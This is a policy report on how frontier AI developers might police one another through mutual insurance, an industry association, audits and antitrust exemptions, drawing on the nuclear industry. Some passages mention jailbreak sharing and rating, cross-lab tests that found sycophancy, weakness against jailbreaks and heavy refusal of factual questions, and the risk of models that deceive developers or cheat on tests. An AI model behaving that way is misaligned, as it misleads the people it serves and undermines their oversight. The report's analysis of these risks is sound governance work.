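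Firms can also pay for one another's safety more easily when there are few of them. In the nuclear example, 26 of the 49 firms that gained from the operator's safety measure would have had to pool their money to cover its cost of about $5 million a year. If four rivals shared the same total gain, each would get $2.45 million, and three of them could cover the cost. The rivals would still have to satisfy antitrust law, and they might prefer to keep the money as long as they gained customers from the operator's accidents.

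Some developers would remain outside any American association. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same month, President Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy and run the model, and no association or government can recall every copy. Hassabis told Axios that such models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

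Hassabis's plan would cover every frontier model sold in the United States, open or closed, regardless of its country of origin. Foreign companies that want American customers would then have a reason to comply. Kahn points out that the plan would not cover a model that another government built for its own army.

Companies outside the association also weaken shared fate among its members. If outsiders accounted for half the risk of a serious accident, even perfect policing among members would remove only the other half. American developers could spend heavily on checking one another and still face harsh new rules after an accident with a model they had no way to inspect.

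## Insurance as a lever on AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of NEIL, the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer, which uses INPO's ratings and expects its members to belong to INPO. Developers rely on ordinary business insurance and their own money. Trout wants a law that would push them to form a mutual insurer for the worst accidents. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), one of several start-ups that sell AI insurance or help insurers price it.

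### The cover developers have now

A developer usually holds several policies that might pay for harm its models cause. One covers professional mistakes, such as a bug that an AI agent adds to a customer's code. Another covers injuries and physical damage, and a cyber policy may cover some security breaches. Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers call their cover for it "silent". Courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. According to Trout, insurance brokers in 2025 expected such policies to pay for most of the harm AI had caused so far, such as false answers and copyright violations.

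Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording, was about to release exclusions for generative AI. Existing policies already left most catastrophes uncovered. They almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one claim.

Insurers may also be underestimating the risk they still carry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

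In its October 2026 S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance didn't fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit.

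Anthropic can pay for a lot itself, since it had about $131 billion on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some of the largest technology companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft, own "captives", subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can arrange cover that the market doesn't offer, but the money at risk is still largely the parent's own.

### When insurance reduces harm

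People take less care when somebody else will pay for their accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more, leaving them with part of each loss, or refusing cover until they fix a fault. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if this loss prevention outweighs the carelessness caused by the cover.

This can happen only if companies would spend too little on safety without insurance. Otherwise, the insurer has nothing to improve. Trout thinks AI developers do spend too little on preventing catastrophes. They are racing for customers, much of their safety research would also benefit rivals, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. The developer most willing to build a powerful system quickly may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurance premium would turn part of the cost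 of a possible future disaster into an expense this year, which is harder for managers to ignore.

The case for insurance is weaker for routine failures, because a developer with an unreliable chatbot already loses customers. It has less reason to prevent a rare accident that mostly hurts strangers. In studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seemed to reduce them. This is useful evidence, although a storage tank is much easier to inspect than an AI model.

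Insurers also need a reason to work on reducing risk. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give policies above about $100 million far more attention than small ones. An insurer with no competitors can invest in safety research without losing the customers it has made safer to a cheaper rival. Mutuals have a particularly good record because their policyholders benefit directly from fewer losses.

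If victims have to prove negligence, a developer and its insurer can save money by hiding evidence or keeping the industry's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

One common argument for compulsory insurance, that a company unable to pay for a disaster has too little to lose from causing one, has become less convincing since Trout wrote in 2025. He thought a sudden $20 billion bill, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, might bankrupt start-ups such as Anthropic. By October 2026, such a bill would have taken about 15 per cent of the money Anthropic had on hand. The argument still applies to smaller developers and to accidents costing hundreds of billions, but no insurer could cover accidents that large anyway. Trout had already put more weight on the race for customers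 and on overconfidence, problems that having more money doesn't solve.

### A compulsory mutual for catastrophes

Trout proposes that the law require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, with no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.

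He rejects a broader rule that would make many companies buy, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would compete for that business by charging too little, learn from claims as they came in, and exclude catastrophes if the rule let them. Learning from claims works when losses are small and frequent, but an insurer's first catastrophe may bankrupt it.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell the larger policy. From conversations with them, Trout estimates that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout, compared with a typical 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

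The developers would then have to create their own insurer, as the utilities did with NEIL. Engineers on loan from the developers could help it judge the risk. If the developers couldn't agree, the government could force ordinary insurers to provide the cover jointly, which would cost more. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive insurer, one that it owns. A captive has little reason to challenge its parent's optimism, and if the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones would struggle to find cover.

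At a premium of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, so the premium would equal a little over two days' revenue. A 10 per cent discount for good safety work would be worth about five hours' revenue. As with NEIL, the discount would probably matter much less than the threat of losing cover. A developer that legally needed insurance would have to fix whatever its insurer insisted on, or stop. But that threat depends on the legal requirement, because without one a rich developer could go uninsured.

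Trout and colleagues return to catastrophes in their July 2026 paper, which suggests a dedicated mutual for frontier developers, special liability rules, a government backstop to pay losses beyond what private insurers can bear, and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Its authors include people from AIUC, several insurance companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, although they don't all endorse every claim.

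The paper also explains why this can't wait for a disaster. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. The authors think an AI accident causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover in the same way. For now, they advise ordinary insurers to exclude losses that begin with a fault in a third-party model, because three suppliers account for over 80 per cent of deployments and one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. That is sensible for the insurers, but it would leave customers with losses that they might try to recover from the developer.

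### The lessons of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) make the main case against relying on insurers in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped insurers would work out which precautions stopped attacks and give discounts to companies that took them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to make computers more secure.

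Cyber insurers lacked good data, because companies hid many attacks and the attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. They also struggled to check a customer's security, so they mostly relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up basing prices on a company's revenue and industry, so better security barely lowered the premium.

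Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way, because AI changes quickly and even its developers disagree about how to make it safe. They want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests instead. Congress didn't order companies running critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, a decade after the meeting, and Schwarcz and Wolff don't want the government to lose another decade waiting for insurers.

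Trout reads the same history more favourably. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims across the American cyber market came to only 32 per cent of premiums. He blames the later surge in claims on the pandemic, which insurers had failed to plan for. But this evidence shows only that insurers charged enough overall, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't really dispute, not that insurers made their customers safer.

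Multi-factor authentication is better evidence for that. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says it became standard because insurers were nervous about cyberattacks. An insurer can demand a specific precaution even if it can't calculate how much safer each customer is. Trout adds that a crude premium based on the size of a business still makes a dangerous activity more expensive, so companies may do less of it.

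A mutual would avoid one of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, which is that cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers and can't afford to study each one closely. With five members and no competitors, a mutual could keep a team of engineers at every member. But it would still need to know what those engineers should look for. Nobody has a precaution against dangers such as a model deceiving its developers that is as well proven as multi-factor authentication is in cybersecurity.

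### How an AI mutual would differ from NEIL

| | NEIL | A mutual of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover | The NRC requires property insurance or equivalent protection | No such rule yet |
| Who suffers the insured loss | Mainly the plant's owner | Mainly outsiders, who have to claim against the developer |
| Hazard | Familiar reactors that run for decades | Models that developers replace within months |
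| Inspector | INPO and NEIL's own engineers | None that all the developers trust |
| Members | The owners of more than 50 sites, most with similar assets at risk | A handful of companies with very different wealth |

The second row may be the hardest to change. A utility with a wrecked reactor has lost its own property, whatever a court decides. An AI developer may lose very little after an accident unless its victims can sue successfully. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). Lawmakers have been moving away from liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that California dropped it as the focus of its 2025 AI law, which makes developers report risks and limits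 financial penalties to $1 million. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability.

Liability also makes peer review riskier for the company under review. If a reviewer reported that an AI model's safeguards were weak, accident victims would want the report as evidence. Cyber insurers already avoid collecting some details of attacks for this reason. Strict liability would reduce the risk, because victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but a damaging report could still increase a jury's award.

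American Nuclear Insurers is a closer model than NEIL in one respect, because it is the pool that covers harm to the public. Trout reports that it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on an engineering score. So a liability insurer that understands the technology can reward safety through its premiums.

That understanding would go out of date much faster in AI. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer could start a one-year policy with one model and end it with another that handles tasks eight times as long. The mutual would have to reassess members whenever they built a much stronger model, and would need the right to suspend cover mid-year.

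### One large loss among five members

Suppose five developers form a mutual that covers each of them for up to $2 billion. Each pays $100 million a year, and nobody has an accident for two years. The mutual then holds $1 billion, ignoring running costs and investment income. In the third year, before anyone has paid again, one member's model causes $2 billion of damage.

The mutual pays out everything it has and asks its five members for another $1 billion. If they split that equally, each pays $200 million. Each also loses the $200 million it had already paid in, which the mutual might otherwise have returned, so the accident costs each of the four developers not responsible for it $400 million. If the developer responsible can't pay its share of the extra $1 billion, the cost to each of the others rises to $450 million. In a mutual with 60 equal members, the same loss would cost each about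 $33 million.

The other four would have a good reason to watch one another, but it might not be strong enough. In the last section's example, each rival gained $1.25 billion of business from a developer's accident. A $400 million insurance bill would offset only about a third of that gain. With five equal members, the insured loss would have to exceed $6.25 billion before each member's share of the bill outweighed its gain.

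The developer that had the accident also pays only $400 million of the $2 billion. Suppose a precaution costing $10 million a year would have cut its yearly chance of such an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Without insurance, the developer would have bought the precaution, because it would have saved an expected $20 million a year. As a member of the mutual, it would have saved only $4 million, so it wouldn't have. The other four members would have saved the remaining $16 million, and they could restore the incentive by taking up to that much off the developer's premium if it takes the precaution.

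To use insurance to encourage a precaution, a mutual owned by AI developers would have to know that the precaution works. If it had five members, each with a 2 per cent chance of an accident each year, it would receive about one claim a decade, far too few to learn from. It would have to rely on tests and inspections, and the people best able to judge them work for the members, who compete with each other.

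A larger accident would exhaust the mutual. If it limited the call on members to ten times their yearly premium, as NEIL's 2014 policy did, it could raise $5 billion on top of the $1 billion it held. Paying for a $20 billion accident in full would take $3.8 billion from each member. Alphabet or Microsoft could afford that, but a smaller developer might not, and the richest members would then have to cover its share. The richest members would also gain least from the mutual, since they can already pay for most accidents themselves. They would probably demand control of it in return for joining, or stay out unless the law stopped them from using their own captive insurers.

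## Ratings, accreditation and exclusion among AI developers

AI developers could grade, certify or expel one another without waiting for an insurer or a regulator. They already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. But the Forum exists mainly to exchange information and agree on good practice, and its published terms don't give it the power to inspect, grade or expel members.

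### The Frontier Model Forum

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and promise at least three years of funding. The Forum therefore looks at companies' safety records when they apply. If a company later weakened its reviews, other members could complain, but the Forum has published no procedure for suspending or expelling a member.

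The Forum also has little money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its latest yearly income as $3 million, or $500,000 per member, compared with about $5 million per member at INPO. Anthropic took in as much roughly every 50 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the members could easily afford inspectors. The Forum's board consists mostly of heads of policy and public affairs, who can pass on a warning but probably can't hold back a model. The chief executives on INPO's board can order a repair.

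The Forum's main achievement is a March 2025 agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They have exchanged collections of "jailbreaks", techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures.

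The agreement is voluntary. INPO requires its members to report events, but when WANO only requested reports, it found that about 30 reactors sent none. An AI developer that has had an embarrassing incident has the same temptation not to report it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. This is probably the closest AI developers have come to peer review in public.

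Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI's o3 did better, and was the only model from either company that showed no tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following a developer's instructions over a user's but weaker against some jailbreaks. On tests of factual knowledge, Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong.

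Each company found real faults in the other's models and said so publicly. But the models were already on sale, so the results couldn't affect their release, and neither company had to act on them. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that same month, did better on several of the weaknesses, but it had been developing that model anyway.

A developer can also lose access to a competitor's model. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Unlike AI developers testing a competitor's model, INPO inspectors don't have to worry that a utility will suspect them of wanting to copy its reactor.

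### Public scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes a safety index that gives each developer a letter grade. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more powerful systems. The highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition was still a C+. Companies published more about their safety work over this period, but governments were also asking them to, so it is hard to attribute any particular change to the index.

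Companies can easily dismiss a low grade from a campaign group, especially when every company gets one. The index also relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can earn credit for a well-written policy that nobody follows.

A scorecard based on how models behave in tests might work better than a letter grade, because a customer choosing an AI agent has an obvious reason to avoid one that cheats on its tasks. It would have to grade each model separately, since a single grade for a company could hide large differences between its products. But developers might train their models to pass those particular tests.

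The Frontier Model Forum has begun to rate jailbreaks, though not the companies whose models they work on. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a scale that combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December. If members also agreed to record how quickly each of them fixed the most serious jailbreaks, they would have the start of a company rating based on something more concrete than a general impression of safety.

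### A private meeting of rival chief executives

INPO's private meeting works partly because a utility's chief executive can't do much with bad news about another company's plant. An AI executive could use such news to take customers from a competitor. In the earlier invented example, each rival gained $1.25 billion of business after a developer had an accident, and a rival might win some of that business just by letting customers hear about the developer's bad grade.

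AI developers would also find it harder than utilities to explain a bad grade without revealing secrets. A utility chief can describe a maintenance backlog in detail without losing anything, but an AI executive who promises to repair a safeguard before the next model's release tells competitors roughly when to expect that model.

The meeting would carry legal risk too. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a September suit that accuses the four companies of harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. Such plaintiffs could also ask about a closed annual meeting of the companies' heads. The association could have a lawyer present and ban talk of prices or release dates, but the conversation would then be less frank than at INPO's meeting.

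On the other hand, the group would be small enough for everyone to remember what the others had promised. AI companies also have an audience that utilities lack, namely their own researchers. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). He joined Anthropic within weeks. A developer whose safety staff learned of a poor grade might lose people it can't easily replace. The association could therefore get some of the effect of INPO's meeting by showing each company's grade to that company's directors and safety researchers, but not to its rivals.

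Pay is currently a weak incentive, as no AI developer is publicly known to tie its chief executive's pay to an outside judgement of AI safety. Microsoft comes closest, since its senior executives' bonuses depend partly on cybersecurity. After serious security failures, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year to June 2024, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. But the cut was mainly symbolic, because his total pay that year was about $79 million, most of it in shares.

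### Certification by outside auditors

Certification avoids some of these problems because rivals don't have to see one another's secrets. The fullest proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), under which independent auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best work in the industry. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so an audit of released products alone could have missed the faults behind them.

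The proposal's four "assurance levels" describe how far a reader can trust the audit. Level 1 roughly matches the best that outside testers manage today, and relies heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. They judged in January that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

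Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, training records and use of computing power, and interview staff. INPO's teams have comparable access to a plant. But a plant changes slowly enough for accreditation to last four years, while an AI audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, and want new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

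The paper has nearly fifty authors, some of whom work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business from its advice. But it also aims to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and it suggests looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Without outside pressure, a developer may have little reason to agree to a demanding audit and could choose an easy one or none at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, and that government contracts require developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks.

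RAND, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about certification by an industry consortium in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). In the scheme the paper describes, a developer registers its model, assesses itself and undergoes an outside audit. A committee then decides whether to list it on a public register. The consortium can order corrections, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and announce the reason. These powers are stronger than any in the Forum's terms, although the scheme covers only security against theft, misuse and tampering.

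Mitch and colleagues nevertheless rated the likelihood of compliance "medium-low", because a developer that stayed out would risk only its reputation. They rated it higher for a scheme in which developers need authorisation to sell to the federal government, and highest for compulsory standards. They also expect a consortium to keep its standards lenient so that companies will join. Evidence from Responsible Care partly supports this pessimism, since compulsory outside certification made no measurable difference to its members' emissions or accidents.

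Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would certify auditors, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its enforcement powers remain unclear.

### What government recognition would add

INPO's accreditation has legal force because it helps a plant show that it obeys the federal training rule. An AI certificate would need a similar legal duty behind it. The EU's AI Act might supply that duty. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets them use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission could treat a good audit as further evidence of compliance.

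American law offers less to build on. Some states require developers to publish safety frameworks, so a state could accept an audit as evidence that a company follows its own framework. But passing the audit would prove little if the framework contained only weak commitments.

Losing the certificate would also need a predictable consequence. The NRC would normally inspect a plant that lost accreditation. A government could similarly promise to run its own tests on an uncertified developer's next model, which would delay the release without banning it.

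Finally, the government would have to check the certifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This non-profit could strip auditors of their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The NRC can check the work of INPO's accrediting board by doing its own inspections of a plant's training, but a government without its own technical staff couldn't check AI certifiers this way.

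### What an expelled developer would lose

A utility suspended from INPO could lose its insurance and then its licence, whereas a developer would lose much less if the Frontier Model Forum expelled it.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Could a non-member get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and threat reports | The Forum's members | Partly, and soon perhaps more easily |
| Safety testing by the US government | The Commerce Department | Yes |
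| Federal contracts | Government agencies | Yes, unless agencies start to require certification |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Yes, unless the suppliers refuse |

The jailbreak collections are the best candidate for a club good, since a developer working alone will never find every attack its rivals have seen. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum intends to try sharing information with frontier companies outside the Forum. This is sensible, just as INPO might still warn an expelled utility about a dangerous valve, but it gives companies less reason to join and less to fear from expulsion.

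Companies outside the Forum can also join other initiatives. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others announced an Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Microsoft belongs to both the Alliance and the Forum. The Commerce Department's testing programme is open to companies outside the Forum, and AI Law Wiki (2026) lists xAI, now part of SpaceX, among the five developers taking part. According to Just Security, neither SpaceX's AI unit nor any start-up or smaller company has joined the Forum.

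Complying with a serious finding could cost a developer far more than these incentives are worth. Anthropic's revenue is about $90 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10 per cent, delaying its release by two weeks because of a finding would cost about $126 million. The company could hire a large team to search for jailbreaks with that money.

Computing power is the one benefit a developer might be unable to do without. Three of the Forum's six members rent it out on a huge scale, and many AI companies depend on them. If all three refused to serve an expelled developer, it could struggle to train or run its models. But an agreement among the three to refuse service is the kind of exclusion that antitrust law is most likely to forbid.

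### How antitrust law treats exclusion

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other joint conduct under the "rule of reason", by considering its actual effect on competition. An agreement to exclude a rival can fall into either category, and two Supreme Court cases help to show which one applies.

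The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone wires to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the Exchange's authority under federal law to police its members didn't protect it from antitrust liability when it gave the dealer no notice, explanation or hearing.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about a hundred office-supply shops had expelled a member, also without a hearing. This time the Court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. It said courts should judge such expulsions under the rule of reason unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that a business needs to compete.

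The more a developer needs what an AI association can take away, the better the threat of expulsion works, but the more likely a court is to find the expulsion illegal. Expelling a company from today's Forum would probably be lawful because the company would lose so little.

The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, is fairly optimistic about private safety standards. An association that covers a whole industry will usually have market power, but courts have approved many product standards that were reasonable and applied equally to everyone. Members can even agree not to deploy a product that their standards body has found unsafe. In one case from the paper, makers of steel pipes for electric cables instructed their members to vote against plastic pipes regardless of merit, and the Supreme Court ruled against them. So independent experts, rather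 than rival developers, should decide whether a model is safe enough.

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. An AI association would therefore do better to argue that its standards help competition by letting customers compare products whose safety they can't judge for themselves.

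INPO has never suspended a member, so no court has tested its power to do so. Its procedure would also look fair to a judge, since members know the standards in advance and INPO warns the chief executive and then the directors before it suspends anyone. The utilities mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they had few customers to gain by shutting one another out. AI developers don't yet have a similar record or procedure, and they can't recreate the utilities' separate markets.

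An association could reduce the risk by withdrawing a developer's certificate, publishing its reasons and letting each cloud company, insurer and government agency decide for itself whether to keep dealing with that developer. Companies are generally free to choose their customers as long as they don't coordinate the choice with competitors. Separate decisions would be slower and less certain than a joint refusal, but NEIL and the NRC would also make their own decisions about a utility that INPO had suspended.

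### The exemptions that AI companies have sought

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The response has been hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* conveys the administration's suspicion that the large companies want to keep smaller ones out. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

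A narrower exemption has had more support. In July, two senators and two House members from both parties introduced a bill to let companies share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses (Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The annual defence bill also included a narrow exemption at one point (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

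Even this would not help an association expel anyone. A June amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), apparently an earlier version of the same idea, would require a company to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. It also states that the exemption does not permit "boycotting".

Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' requests imply. The Justice Department and the FTC had already sought views in February on new guidance about collaboration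 between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

Just Security objects that such letters often take months, which is too slow when companies need to respond to an attack. The delay would matter much less for an association's rules on grading and expulsion, which it would write once and use for years. But a letter would not stop an expelled developer from suing, and an AI company fighting for access to computing power could afford very good lawyers.
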